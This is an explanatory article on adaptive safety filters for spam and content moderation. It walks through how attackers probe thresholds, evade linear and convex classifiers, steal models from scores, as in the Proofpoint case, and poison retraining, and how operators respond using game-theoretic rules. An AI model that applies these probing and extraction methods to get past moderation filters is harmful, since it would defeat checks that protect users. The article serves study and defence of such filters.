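# Adaptive safety filters and attackers who learn their thresholds

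## What is an adaptive safety filter, and what can an attacker see of it?

An adaptive safety filter blocks or restricts harmful content and changes its rule in response to what it observes. Email providers use such filters against spam, social networks use them against phishing and abuse, and companies that offer language models use them on users' prompts and the models' answers. A typical filter scores each input and acts when the score reaches a threshold. Attackers trying to get harmful material through can often learn something about this threshold by sending material and watching what happens.

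When operators change a filter's threshold, what an attacker has learned about it can suddenly become useless. The change can also give the attacker new information, and if the filter retrains on its own traffic, the attacker may be able to shift the threshold in their favor. Computer scientists have treated this contest as a game since at least 2004, at first mostly for spam filtering.

### Scores, thresholds and mistakes

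A filter's score is its estimate of how likely an input is to be harmful, and its threshold is the score above which it acts. OpenAI, for example, offers developers a free moderation service that returns a yes-or-no flag for each text or image, along with scores from 0 to 1 for categories such as harassment and violence, and the developer decides what to do with them. Some systems use two thresholds. Moderation API, a company that sells moderation software, describes default settings in its help page *Thresholds* that allow anything scoring below 50%, reject anything above 90% and send the rest to a human reviewer. SpamBayes, a statistical spam filter that Barreno, Nelson and colleagues examined in *The security of machine learning* (2010), also has two thresholds and labels messages that score between them "unsure".

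A filter with a single threshold can make two kinds of mistake. A false positive is a harmless input that the filter blocks, and a false negative is a harmful input that it lets through. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives, so the right balance depends on which mistake does more harm. *How to handle mistakes while using AI to block attacks* (Bursztein, 2018) reports that Gmail users hate to miss an important email but don't much mind deleting occasional spam, so Google reduced the false positive rate to 0.05% and accepted a false negative rate of 0.1%. For account recovery, where a wrong approval gives a hacker someone's account, Bursztein recommended erring on the side of refusal.

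Suppose a filter gives harmless inputs scores spread evenly between 0 and 0.6, and harmful inputs scores spread evenly between 0.5 and 1. The two groups overlap between 0.5 and 0.6, where no threshold can separate them. The filter's total error is the share of harmless inputs it blocks plus the share of harmful inputs it passes.

| Threshold | Harmless inputs blocked | Harmful inputs passed | Cost |
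|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 33.3% | 0% | 0.333 |
| 0.50 | 16.7% | 0% | 0.167 |
| 0.55 | 8.3% | 10% | 0.183 |
| 0.60 | 0% | 20% | 0.200 |
| 0.70 | 0% | 40% | 0.400 |

If nobody reacts to the filter, the best threshold is 0.5, which blocks about 17% of harmless inputs and passes no harmful ones. For a threshold *t* in the overlap between 0.5 and 0.6, the fraction of harmless inputs blocked plus the fraction of harmful inputs passed is (0.6 − *t*)/0.6 + (*t* − 0.5)/0.5 = *t*/3, which increases with *t*. Below 0.5 the filter blocks more harmless inputs without catching any more harmful ones, and above 0.6 it passes more harmful inputs without letting any more harmless ones through.

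The result is sensitive to small changes in how the operator weights the two shares. An operator who gives the harmless share more than 1.2 times the weight of the harmful share should raise the threshold to 0.6, which lets a fifth of the harmful inputs through. The calculation also adds shares rather than counts, so if only one input in a hundred is harmful, a single missed attack weighs as much as 99 wrongly blocked messages. Finally, it assumes that senders behave the same way wherever the threshold is set, but attackers who can lower their scores have no reason to carry on as before.

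### Why operators change the rule

Traffic changes even without attackers. People take up new slang and switch languages, and a topic that was rare last month becomes common. If a news event stretched the range of harmless scores in the example up to 0.7, the same threshold of 0.5 would block 29% of harmless inputs, up from 17%. The operator may not notice. Leong points out in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) that a classifier's accuracy can fall from 95% to 80% without any error signal until someone supplies correct labels. In a live safety system, that can take days or weeks.

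Leong's remedy is a monitor that compares the most recent scores with a frozen sample from the start of the stream and raises an alarm when the two distributions differ too much. In tests on four classifiers, it caught 86.8% of the shifts while staying quiet on a matching stream with no shift. With a window of 100 scores, it needed about 40 inputs on average to detect a shift. Those streams mostly switched from harmless prompts to harmful ones, a cruder change than a careful attacker would make, and Leong says that the test measures a change in the scores, not a loss of accuracy. On more varied traffic, false alarms rose more than fivefold unless Leong recalibrated the monitor. An operator who gets an alarm therefore still has to find out what caused the scores to change and whether to raise or lower the threshold.

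Attackers are the second reason. *Facebook Immune System* (Stein, Chen and Mangla, 2011) describes a cycle that the company's engineers expected: attackers launch a campaign, the system detects it, the defence takes hold, and the attackers change the campaign and return. Phishers first sent messages with predictable subject lines, which Facebook could filter by their text, then broke up the text with punctuation and images. Facebook responded by using signals that were harder to fake, such as users' spam reports and the network addresses that messages came from. In one attack, the volume of phishing messages grew for hours before the system detected the attack in the eighth hour. The engineers preferred a rough filter now to a better one later. They considered a 2% false positive rate today, on an attack that has reached 1,000 users, better than a 1% rate tomorrow, on an attack that has reached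 100,000.

Complaints about wrong blocks push in the opposite direction. In December 2024 Meta was removing millions of items a day and estimated that one or two in every ten of these removals may have been mistakes. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the company then raised the thresholds of its automated systems, switched off some that erred too often, and in some cases required several layers of review before a removal. Mistakes in the United States fell by half in about three months. Over the same period, the prevalence of bullying and harassment on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%, and that of violent and graphic content from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%. Meta attributed the first increase to a burst of sharing in March, and the second partly to its effort to make fewer mistakes. These are the company's own figures, and since it changed several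 things at once, they can't show the effect of the higher thresholds alone.

### Four kinds of adaptation

The simplest change is to retune the threshold and leave the scoring alone. Moderation API sells a tool that compares the scores of items human moderators have already allowed or rejected, then suggests the thresholds that would have matched their decisions most often. Because retuning moves only the cut-off, a message that scored higher than another before still does afterwards.

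Retraining the classifier can change the order of the scores. In the example above, retuning moves the threshold and leaves the scores fixed, while retraining changes both groups of scores and may shrink or widen their overlap. Retraining can also change a filter's rule unintentionally. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model behind its moderation service and warns developers that policies built on its scores may need recalibration. A developer who keeps a threshold of 0.8 through an upgrade may end up with a filter that flags different content.

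An operator can also vary strictness by user or context. Facebook's engineers allowed for a more aggressive spam classifier on pages whose administrators wanted one, and for different treatment by region, because contact that is normal in one culture is a nuisance in another. Meta kept proactively hiding bullying from teenagers after it had relaxed enforcement elsewhere. Such a filter has several thresholds at once, and it can treat the same post differently depending on who sends it and who would see it.

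Lastly, an operator can add a rule after an incident. Facebook built its system so that engineers could load new rules and models without restarting anything. Stein and colleagues give the example of a rule that moves a message to the spam folder if it contains a link and scores above 0.41 on a classifier named "fakers" and above 0.74 on another for bad links. Rules can also override scores. In Moderation API's software, they run before the general thresholds, and the first matching rule determines the outcome. Rules suit emergencies because they take effect quickly and an engineer can aim them at one campaign, but a narrow rule is easy to evade.

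Large operators do all of these at once, so a sender who notices a change usually can't tell which kind it was.

### What an attacker can see

The most basic thing an attacker can observe is the filter's decision, such as whether a message arrived or a post was removed. Even this may be hard to find out. Facebook sometimes hid a suspected phishing account's messages from everyone except the account itself, so that the phisher would take longer to realise that the attack had failed. Spammers get no confirmation of delivery either, but they can learn a good deal from bounced emails and from images that load from a remote server when someone opens a message. Barreno and colleagues listed removing such channels among the possible defences, but added that an operator can never remove all of them.

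An attacker can also learn from how long a filter takes to act. Facebook ran many checks in under 50 milliseconds, while the user was still acting, but some of the signals behind its classifiers took seconds to update and others up to a day. A post that disappears at once was therefore probably caught by a different part of the system than one that disappears the next morning. Timing also depends on the product. When an application streams a language model's answer word by word, OpenAI's moderation scores for that answer arrive only once it is complete.

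A score helps an attacker more than a bare decision does, because it shows how close an input came to the filter's threshold. OpenAI's scores go to the developer, and users see them only if the developer passes them on. Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, advised operators to give users as little feedback as possible, delay it, and leave out confidence values and detailed error codes. Yet honest users want to know why a filter blocked something, and Gmail puts a banner on suspicious messages that explains the danger in plain words. The banner is meant for the recipient, but a spammer can also see it by opening an account and sending messages to it.

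European law limits what an operator can withhold from users. The Digital Services Act, in the text published by the Council of the European Union, obliges hosting services to give users a "clear and specific statement of reasons" when they remove or demote a post or suspend an account. The statement must name the rule or law at issue, give the facts behind the decision, and disclose any use of automated means, but it need not include a score or threshold. The duty doesn't extend to "deceptive high-volume commercial content", so bulk spammers can't demand an explanation. All but the smallest platforms must also give users at least six months to complain, and they may not decide complaints by automation alone. A sender who contests a removal therefore gets a second decision on the same item, with a person involved.

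Attackers also learn from penalties. Facebook's system could block an action, demand that the user prove their identity, or disable the account. A banned attacker learns that something tripped the filter but loses the account. An attacker who can buy another account can continue. Bursztein described busy black markets in accounts and network addresses. Operators had helped to create these markets by limiting how often people may post.

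An attacker can also see the filter's behavior change over time. Suppose a sender in the numerical example repeats the same message, with a score of 0.55, and the filter blocks it on Monday but passes it on Friday. The threshold may have risen above 0.55, the operator may have retrained the classifier so that the message now scores lower, or the Friday account may have a more lenient setting. The sender has learned that Monday's knowledge is out of date, but has only an ambiguous hint about what replaced it. Sometimes the operator clears up part of the ambiguity, as Meta did when it published that it had raised its thresholds.

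### Learning, evading and changing the rule

An attacker with access to a filter can try to learn its rule, typically by probing, which means sending inputs to find out how the filter decides. Probing may do no direct harm, and the content of a probe can be innocent. An attacker can also attempt evasion, which means changing a harmful input so that the filter lets it through. Learning the rule helps with evasion but isn't required, because an attacker who knows enough about the training data and the method may find a weak spot without sending any probes.

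The attacker can also try to change the rule by poisoning the filter, which means sending data or feedback meant to change what it learns. Poisoning is common enough that Google plans for it. Bursztein reported that between late November 2017 and early 2018, spammers made at least four large attempts to skew Gmail's filter by reporting a great deal of spam as legitimate mail. An attacker may instead want false positives. Barreno and colleagues gave the example of an unscrupulous merchant who profits when a filter blocks a competitor's customers.

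Barreno and colleagues mainly distinguish between "exploratory" attacks, which exploit the classifier as it stands, and "causative" attacks, which influence its training. The distinction matters for adaptation because reducing exposure to one kind of attack can increase exposure to the other. A filter that never changes can't be poisoned after its initial training, but it gives a patient attacker unlimited time to learn how it behaves. Retraining on fresh traffic makes the attacker's knowledge go out of date, but it also adds some of the attacker's own messages to the training data.

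### The filter moves first

A player's best response is the action that serves it best, given what the other player does. In the example, a threshold of 0.5 is the filter's best response to senders who never change. Real spammers, however, work out which wording still reaches inboxes after an email provider deploys a new filter. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits first and a follower responds after seeing the commitment. A provider that thinks ahead will judge a filter by the spam that will arrive after spammers rewrite their messages, and may choose a different threshold from the one that best fits current spam.

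Barreno and colleagues modelled security as a game in which the defender first chooses a learning procedure and the attacker then chooses how to generate inputs. Both are scored on how the resulting classifier performs on those inputs. They also considered a repeated version in which both players remember earlier rounds. This is closer to how an adaptive filter works, since a provider that retrains each week on last week's spam is reacting to spammers as well as moving first. In the standard leader-follower model, the follower sees the leader's full strategy, whereas a spammer sees only delivered messages, bounces and closed accounts, and has to infer the filter's rule from those.

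## How much does each answer from the filter reveal?

An attacker who could give a message any score they liked would find a fixed threshold quickly. Suppose the threshold lies between 0 and 1, and the attacker sends a message that scores 0.5. If the filter blocks it, the threshold is in the lower half of the range; otherwise, it's in the upper half. Each further test at the midpoint of the remaining range halves it again, so ten answers narrow the range to 1/1,024, which gives the threshold to within 0.001. Nine answers can't guarantee that precision, because they can distinguish at most 512 cases and the original range contains 1,000 intervals of length 0.001.

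### Finding the threshold again

Suppose the operator now moves the threshold by at most 0.02 in either direction and leaves it there. An attacker who knows this limit has to search a range of only about 0.041, which takes 6 answers. If the limit is 0.1 in either direction, the attacker still needs only 8. Moving the threshold away from the best setting also increases the filter's error. In the earlier example, lowering it from 0.5 to 0.48 raises the total error from 0.167 to 0.200.

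The filter blocks about half the messages in such a search. An attacker who loses an account with each blocked message may prefer to send more messages and lose fewer accounts. If they can accept only one block, they have to start at the bottom and go up in steps of 0.001, which can take 999 messages. If they can accept two, they need at most 45 messages. They start with a jump of about 0.045 and make each jump slightly shorter than the last. After the first block, they go up in steps of 0.001 from the last message that passed.

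Answers can also be wrong, for example when an email goes missing for reasons unrelated to the filter. Gu and Xu (2023), in *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting*, worked out how many answers a search needs when each one is wrong with probability *p*, independently of the others. Each answer then carries only *I*(*p*) = 1 + *p* log₂ *p* + (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) bits of information. At an error rate of 0.2, that is about 0.28 bits instead of 1. Picking out one of 1,000 positions takes about 10 bits, so the attacker needs about 36 answers on average, or about 47 to keep the chance of a wrong result down to 1%. At an error rate of 0.4, the 36 rises to about 343.

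These are approximations, because the formula becomes exact only as the number of positions grows. The calculation also assumes that the attacker can average out the filter's errors by resending a message. If the filter makes the same mistake about a message every time, the attacker learns nothing by resending it.

### Words instead of scores

Real attackers can't choose a score directly. A spammer chooses words, without knowing which ones the filter counts, how heavily, or whether they raise or lower the score. That leaves an unknown weight for every word, plus the unknown threshold. But the spammer can succeed without learning them all, by finding one version of the message that gets through and still sells the product.

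Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, defined this problem precisely. The attacker has an ideal message, which the filter blocks, and a penalty for every departure from it. Removing the product's name, for instance, would carry a larger penalty than removing most other words. The attacker also has one message that the filter passes, and can send any others to see whether they pass. The goal is to find the message with the lowest penalty that gets through. Lowd and Meek consider a class of filters learnable if some method always finds such a message with a number of queries at most polynomial in the number of features and the size of the descriptions of the filter and the starting messages. A weaker version of the problem accepts any message that gets through with a penalty at most *k* times the minimum.

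Their main results concern linear filters, which multiply each feature by a weight, add up the products and block the message if the sum exceeds a threshold. Many spam filters worked this way. If the features can take any value, the attacker can get as close to the minimum cost as they like. The attacker starts with a blocked message and changes its features one at a time to match a message that passed. When the filter's decision flips, the last feature changed must have a nonzero weight. The attacker then repeatedly halves the range of that feature to get very close to the boundary. From there they can measure each other weight by changing its feature until the decision flips again.

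The evasion that takes the least effort then changes only the feature that lowers the sum most per unit of effort. If cutting exclamation marks lowers the sum by 3 for 2 units of effort, and adding ordinary words lowers it by 2 for 1 unit, the attacker should only add words.

Many filters record only whether a word is present or absent, so an attacker can't approach the boundary gradually by adding half a word. Lowd and Meek proved that even deciding whether a given word can ever change such a filter's decision is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Evasion is still feasible. If all word changes count equally, a simple method finds a message that gets through with at most twice the minimum number of changes. It starts from a message that gets through, then undoes a change or replaces two changes with one whenever the result still gets through, and stops when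 it can do neither. If another message got through with fewer than half as many changes, its most helpful change would outweigh the two least helpful changes in the current message, so the method could still make a replacement.

Some rules resist this kind of search. Lowd and Meek gave the example of a filter that blocks everything except two exact messages. An attacker who has one of them can find the other only by a lucky guess or an exhaustive search. But no email provider could use a filter that strict.

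To test the method on spam, Lowd and Meek trained two linear filters, one naive Bayes and one maximum entropy, on 500,000 Hotmail messages that the recipients had labelled by hand. Each filter used almost 290,000 features. The simulated attacker could change only words from a given list, apart from some extra freedom at the start. They ran the attack 1,000 times for each combination of filter and list.

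| Words the attacker could change | Filter | Median words changed | Median queries | Most queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23,000 dictionary words | Naive Bayes | 23 | 261,000 | 6,472,000 |
| 23,000 dictionary words | Maximum entropy | 10 | 119,000 | 646,000 |
| 1,000 common words | Naive Bayes | 34 | 25,000 | 656,000 |
| 1,000 common words | Maximum entropy | 12 | 10,000 | 95,000 |
| 1,000 random words | Naive Bayes | 31 | 23,000 | 755,000 |
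| 1,000 random words | Maximum entropy | 12 | 9,000 | 78,000 |

The attacker usually found a message within 17% of the minimum cost, and the worst result was 50% above it. These figures leave out the 16.3% of runs against naive Bayes and the 27.6% of runs against maximum entropy in which the attacker never found a first word that mattered.

The query counts are thousands of times higher than the ten needed to locate a threshold. Most of the queries test words one by one, and the attacker often learns only that a particular swap fails. Lowd and Meek designed the method to be easy to analyze, and they expected that a spammer who knew the field could succeed with far fewer queries.

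### Evasion without a map of the boundary

In *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010) extended the problem to filters whose blocked or accepted region is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Both regions of a linear filter are convex. A detector that accepts everything within a certain distance of normal traffic has a convex accepted region. The number of queries needed to reconstruct the boundary of a convex region can grow exponentially with the number of features, but Nelson and colleagues showed that evasion can take far fewer queries.

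Suppose a filter's blocked region is convex and the attacker's cost is a weighted sum of the changes to each feature. With two features, the messages that cost exactly *C* form a diamond around the ideal message. With *D* features, they form a shape with 2*D* corners, each of which changes only one feature. If the filter blocks every corner, it also blocks everything inside the shape, because the blocked region is convex, so evasion must cost more than *C*. If any corner gets through, the attacker has an evasion that costs *C*. The attacker can therefore narrow down the minimum cost by repeated halving, just as with the threshold.

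For example, suppose that there are 100 features and the attacker knows that the smallest change that evades the filter has a size between 1 and 100. Nine rounds of at most 200 queries each, or at most 1,800 in total, will find an evasion within 1% of the minimum size. Nelson and colleagues also gave a version that needs fewer queries, and they proved that no method can guarantee success with fewer than 100 queries.

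Other cases are much harder for the attacker. If only the accepted region is convex, the number of queries in their method grows roughly with the fifth power of the number of features. For 100 features, that is roughly 10 billion queries, far more than any spammer could send. The difficulty also depends on how the attacker measures the size of a change. Under ordinary straight-line distance, many small changes can add up to less than one large one, so the attacker can no longer examine one feature at a time. With 100 features and a convex blocked region, guaranteeing a result within 10% of the smallest change that evades the filter would take more than 10³⁷ queries. This is a worst-case bound, and a particular filter may be much easier to evade.

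Nelson and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows the features and can submit any combination of them. They said that a real spammer has to write an email that produces the right combination, which is generally difficult. They also noted that searching around the ideal message makes it easier for the operator to infer what the attacker wants to send. They assumed that the filter stays fixed during the search, and left open whether the attack would work on a filter that learns from the queries.

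### A decision or a score

A yes-or-no decision carries at most one bit of information. A score with three decimal places can take about a thousand values, so it can carry about ten bits. A score can also change with every edit to the message, while the decision changes only when the score crosses the threshold.

In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) copied models to measure how much more an attacker learns from probabilities than from decisions alone. One type was logistic regression, a linear model that converts its weighted sum into a probability. An attacker who sees the probability can reverse the conversion, so each answer gives a linear equation in the unknown weights. A model with *d* features has *d* + 1 unknowns, so *d* + 1 answers are enough. In tests on two-class models, this took 41 queries on average, and the copies agreed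 with the originals on every test input. With only the decisions, Lowd and Meek's method needed about 2,050 queries, 50 times as many.

Withholding scores therefore slows copying but doesn't prevent it. Tramèr and colleagues also tried repeatedly retraining the copy and querying the service on the inputs the copy was least certain about. Using decisions alone, the copies matched the original linear models on more than 99% of inputs after an average of 827 queries. The method worked about as well when the attacker controlled only the raw input and the service extracted the features, where Lowd and Meek's method fails. Withholding scores made a bigger difference for small neural networks. With scores, about 5,400 queries gave copies that were more than 99.9% accurate, while 108,200 queries without scores gave copies that were 98% to 99% accurate.

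The largest of the two-class models had 112 features. By the same arithmetic, copying one of Lowd and Meek's filters exactly would take about 290,000 scored messages, although a rough copy that covered the most useful words could be enough for a spammer.

An attacker can learn from scores how each word raises or lowers a message's score, but needs decisions to find the threshold. An attacker who sees both can use the scores to build a copy of the filter, test drafts on it privately, and save live messages for locating the threshold.

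### The Proofpoint case

Proofpoint's Email Protection, a filtering product for organizations, wrote spam scores into message headers, the technical lines that email programs normally hide. In 2019 the security researchers Will Pearce and Nick Landers wrote code that used these scores to copy the model behind them. *Proofpoint Functional Extraction* (Pearce and Landers, 2019) describes the code as an attack on the company's scoring system that worked by "stealing scored datasets". Pearce and Landers presented it in a talk at the security conference DerbyCon on September 7, 2019 (DerbyCon, *42*, 2019).

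Outsiders could obtain the scores through bounced emails, without access to anyone's mailbox. If someone wrote to an address that didn't exist, Proofpoint's filter could score the message and pass it to the organization's mail server, which would return it with the score header attached.

PromptRiskDB's *ProofPoint Evasion*, an entry in an online collection of attacks on AI systems, describes what the researchers did next. Pearce and Landers chose one of the several scores in the headers, "mlxlogscore", because it was related to the product's other scores for spam and phishing. It generally ran from 1 to 999, with higher numbers for safer messages. They trained a neural network to predict this score from the words in an email, then used this copy to find which words raised the score, such as "asset" and "calculation", and which lowered it, such as "software" and "unsub". They used these findings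 to write malicious emails that received better scores from the real system. Proofpoint could not observe the experiments on the copy, because the researchers ran them offline.

In March 2020 MITRE, the organization that runs the CVE catalogue of software vulnerabilities, published the flaw as CVE-2019-20634. The record covers the product up to September 8, 2019, and gives the flaw a low severity score of 3.7 out of 10.

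Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) argued that the copy was of limited use to an attacker because the company updated its spam rules every five minutes. A spammer who needed 9,000 answers, the lowest median in Lowd and Meek's experiments, would have to send 30 messages a second to finish between two updates. But the spammer has to finish that quickly only if each update changes most of what they have learned. Proofpoint didn't say how much a typical update changed, and a new rule against one campaign could leave the scores of most other messages unchanged.

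The company's second point was that the vast majority of its customers also used a newer engine alongside the one that Pearce and Landers had copied. The newer engine updated its scoring in real time and separately for each recipient. This is a stronger defence, because a copy built from one recipient's scores would not match the filter protecting someone else. It is hard to judge how much the filters differed, because Proofpoint published no measurements of how well a copy worked across recipients or how fast it lost accuracy.

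Proofpoint also said that the copied score was an intermediate result and that the product didn't use it directly to block spam. AVID (2023), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, gives a simpler account, in which a message is labelled as spam if its overall score is too low. Even an intermediate score could be useful to an attacker if it correlated with the final decision, and Pearce and Landers had picked this one for its relationship with the other scores. But a better score doesn't guarantee delivery. PromptRiskDB reports that the emails bypassed the live system, whereas MITRE's description mentions only "preferable scores", with delivery as the attacker's goal. The case is good evidence that scores in headers are enough to build an informative copy, but weak evidence about how much malicious email would have reached inboxes, or for how long.

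Besides relying on fast updates, the company advised customers to have the product check that a recipient exists before passing a message on, which would stop the bounces. Customers could also remove the scores from the headers, which Proofpoint said did not make the filter less effective.

### When the filter moves during the search

Lowd and Meek ended their paper by asking whether the knowledge used to defeat a filter today would be useful tomorrow. For a single threshold, that depends on how far the threshold moves between one response from the filter and the next. *Learning to Price Against a Moving Target* (Paes Leme, Sivan and colleagues, 2021) studies a seller who posts a price, sees only whether the buyer accepts it, and tries to track changes in what the buyer is willing to pay. A spammer tracking a threshold has the same problem, with the message's score as the price and delivery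 as the sale. In both cases, going even slightly over the limit loses the whole sale or delivery.

Suppose an attacker searches by halving, and the threshold can move by up to *ε* after every answer. Each answer halves the range in which the threshold might lie, and each move then adds *ε* at both ends. A range of length *a* becomes *a*/2 + 2*ε*, so it stops shrinking near 4*ε*. If *ε* is 0.02, the attacker can't get the range below 0.08, however many messages they send. They can narrow it to 0.001 only if the threshold moves by no more than 0.00025 per answer.

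Because *ε* is how far the filter moves per answer, an attacker can reduce it by sending more messages between updates, unless the operator limits the number of messages. A filter that moves by 0.02 once a day is easy to track with six test messages a day.

The attacker doesn't have to search all the time. In the method that Paes Leme and colleagues analyzed, the seller prices at the bottom of the range, where a sale is certain, and lets the range widen until it's worth searching again. They proved that a seller must on average fall short of the best price by an amount of order √*ε* if the buyer's value moves in the worst possible way, and of order *ε*^(2/3) if it drifts at random. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, these are about 0.01 and 0.002 when *ε* is 0.0001. A slowly moving threshold therefore hinders the attacker little. If the movement doesn't speed up over time, knowing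 *ε* in advance hardly improves on these rates, so an operator gains little by keeping the pace of its updates secret.

When an update makes an attacker's earlier answers out of date, the attacker can still learn about the update by resending the same set of test messages. If the operator has only changed the threshold, decisions can flip in just one direction. Raising it, for example, lets some blocked messages through but blocks none that used to pass. So if one message starts getting through and another starts being blocked, the operator must have changed more than the threshold. This helps the attacker judge how much to relearn, because a copy of the filter's scoring still works after a threshold change and they only need to find the new threshold, whereas the copy itself may be wrong if the filter was retrained.

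Over many updates, the attacker may also work out what triggers them. Suppose a filter lowers its threshold by exactly 0.02 after a day with many spam reports and raises it by the same amount after a quiet day. An attacker who knows only that the threshold moves by at most 0.02 needs six answers a day to keep track of it. One who knows the step is always exactly 0.02 needs one answer, to find out whether the threshold went up or down. One who also notices the connection with spam reports may not need to probe at all, and knows how to cause the next move. Knowledge of the update rule stays useful until the operator changes the rule, even though the threshold itself changes every day.

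## What is the best rule when senders respond to it?

An operator who expects attackers to find the threshold can choose one that still works after they find it. In the running example, harmless inputs have scores between 0 and 0.6, harmful inputs have scores between 0.5 and 1, and a threshold of 0.5 gives the lowest total error, 0.167. Suppose attackers can reword a harmful input to lower its score by up to 0.2 without making it less harmful. If the threshold stays at 0.5, the 40% of harmful inputs that started between 0.5 and 0.7 get through, and the total error rises to 0.567.

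| Threshold | Harmless inputs blocked | Harmful inputs passed after rewording | Cost | Cost if nobody responds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 66.7% | 0% | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| 0.30 | 50.0% | 0% | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.40 | 33.3% | 20% | 0.533 | 0.333 |
| 0.50 | 16.7% | 40% | 0.567 | 0.167 |
| 0.60 | 0% | 60% | 0.600 | 0.200 |

The best threshold is now 0.3. Between 0.3 and 0.6, the total error is (0.6 − *t*)/0.6 + (*t* − 0.3)/0.5 = 0.4 + *t*/3, which increases with *t*. Below 0.3, the filter blocks more harmless inputs without stopping any more harmful ones. At 0.3, the filter stops every harmful input but also blocks half of all harmless ones.

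Rewording added 0.4 to the total error, and the best possible threshold removes only 0.067 of that. The operator's choice of threshold mostly determines who the errors hurt. If one input in a hundred is harmful, lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 stops 40 more harmful inputs out of every 10,000 inputs, but also blocks 3,300 more harmless ones. An operator who weights the share of harmless inputs blocked more than 1.2 times as heavily as the share of harmful inputs missed should still choose 0.6, but that threshold now lets 60% of the harmful inputs through.

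### Working backwards from the disguise

A filter that uses a message's words can do better than this, because a disguised message may look different from an innocent one with the same score. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) shows how a spam filter could use that difference. It starts with an ordinary naive Bayes filter and a spammer who has complete knowledge of it. For each blocked message, the spammer finds the cheapest set of changes that brings the score below the threshold, and makes them if they cost less than a delivered message is worth.

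The operator's new filter then works backwards from each message that the old filter would pass, adding up the probabilities of all the spam messages that a spammer would have turned into it. Since every change takes effort, the spammer makes only the ones they need, so undoing any single change would get the message blocked again.

Dalvi and colleagues tested this on 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages from a linguistics mailing list. They counted a wrongly blocked message ten times as much as a missed spam. When spammers changed nothing, the ordinary filter missed 94 spam messages. When spammers could add up to 20 words to each message, it missed all 481, while the new filter missed 93. When they could instead replace up to 20 words with synonyms, the ordinary filter missed 408 and the new one 164. In the test with added words, the ordinary filter also wrongly blocked two legitimate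 messages, and the new one blocked none. Spam now rarely arrived in its original form, so a message that resembled unaltered spam was probably legitimate.

These results are much better than the running example would suggest, partly because of the order of moves. The simulated spammers responded to the old filter. The operator then responded to the spammers, knowing exactly what each change cost them, and the spammers had no chance to respond to the new filter.

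### Committing to a rule in advance

In *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, Brückner and Scheffer (2011) modeled spam filtering as a Stackelberg game, in which the operator chooses a filter first and the spammer then responds to it. They rejected two simpler models. One assumes the spammer wants to hurt the filter as much as possible, which is too pessimistic because a spammer wants sales and doesn't care about the filter's accuracy for its own sake. The other assumes both sides choose at the same time, which fails if the spammer can probe the filter first.

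The resulting problem has two levels. Let *w* be the filter's weights, *xᵢ* an original message, *yᵢ* its true label and *zᵢ* the version that the sender eventually sends. With every message counting equally, the two sides solve:

- **Operator:** choose *w* to minimize the average of *L*(*w*·*zᵢ*, *yᵢ*), plus (*ρ*/2)‖*w*‖²
- **Senders:** given *w*, choose each *zᵢ* to minimize *S*(*w*·*zᵢ*) + (*λ*/2)‖*zᵢ* − *xᵢ*‖²

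*L* is the operator's loss from giving a message the wrong score, and the *ρ* term discourages needlessly large weights. *S* is the sender's loss, which grows with the score, and *λ* sets the penalty for changing a message. The operator has to evaluate each possible *w* by the messages senders would send in response. If senders have several equally good responses, the operator assumes they choose the one worst for the filter.

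In the model, the senders know *w* fully. The operator knows the senders' losses and costs, and has a sample of correctly labeled past mail.

In the simplest case, *S* is the score itself, and the sender's best response is *zᵢ* = *xᵢ* − *w*/*λ*, which lowers every score by ‖*w*‖²/*λ*. With ‖*w*‖² = 2 and *λ* = 10, every score falls by 0.2. The drop depends on how the operator distributes the weights. A filter that puts a weight of 1 on a single word has ‖*w*‖² = 1, while one that spreads the same total evenly over 100 words has ‖*w*‖² = 0.01, so senders can lower its scores only a hundredth as much. An operator who anticipates the response can therefore choose weights that make scores harder to lower, as well as changing the threshold.

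Two-level problems like this are NP-hard in general. Brückner and Scheffer made theirs easier to solve by assuming that senders can change any feature by any amount, even adding half a word. That assumption reduces the two levels to one, though standard software may still find only a local optimum, a solution that no small change would improve.

They tested several versions on four collections of real email. They trained each filter on 200 spam and 200 legitimate messages from the oldest part of a collection, then tested it on later mail in date order. One version used a logistic loss for the senders, which gives them little reason to change a message that already scores low. It did significantly better than ordinary logistic regression in 57 comparisons and significantly worse in 5. Against the model in which both sides choose at once, it did better in 16 and worse in 14. Anticipating a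 response therefore helped a great deal, but it mattered little whether senders in the model saw the filter first.

The gains were small on the TREC 2007 collection, which covers only about three months. Brückner and Scheffer thought its mail had hardly changed in that time. On one of the longer collections, the advantage also shrank as the training sample grew towards 3,200 messages, so a large provider with far more labelled mail might gain less. The spammers in these collections had sent their messages years earlier, so none of them were responding to the filters under test. The experiment shows that these filters coped better with several years of real change in spam, some of which was presumably a response to other filters.

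### When harmless senders respond too

Legitimate senders, as well as spammers, rewrite messages to get past a filter. For example, the sender of a newsletter may avoid words that sound like advertising. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) studies a game in which everyone can respond to the rule, whether or not they deserve to get through. Its opening example is a school that admits pupils partly by the number of books in their homes, because that number predicts success. Parents who learn of the rule can buy books that nobody reads.

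In their model, a classifier *f* gives +1 to inputs it accepts and −1 to those it rejects, and changing *x* into *y* costs *c*(*x*, *y*). A sender picks the *y* that maximizes *f*(*y*) − *c*(*x*, *y*). A sender whose input is already accepted therefore leaves it unchanged. Any other sender switches to the accepted input with the lowest cost if that cost is below 2, the gain from moving from −1 to +1. Let Δ(*x*) be the sender's choice and *h*(*x*) the correct decision about the original input. The operator wants the *f* that maximizes the probability that *f*(Δ(*x*)) = *h*(*x*).

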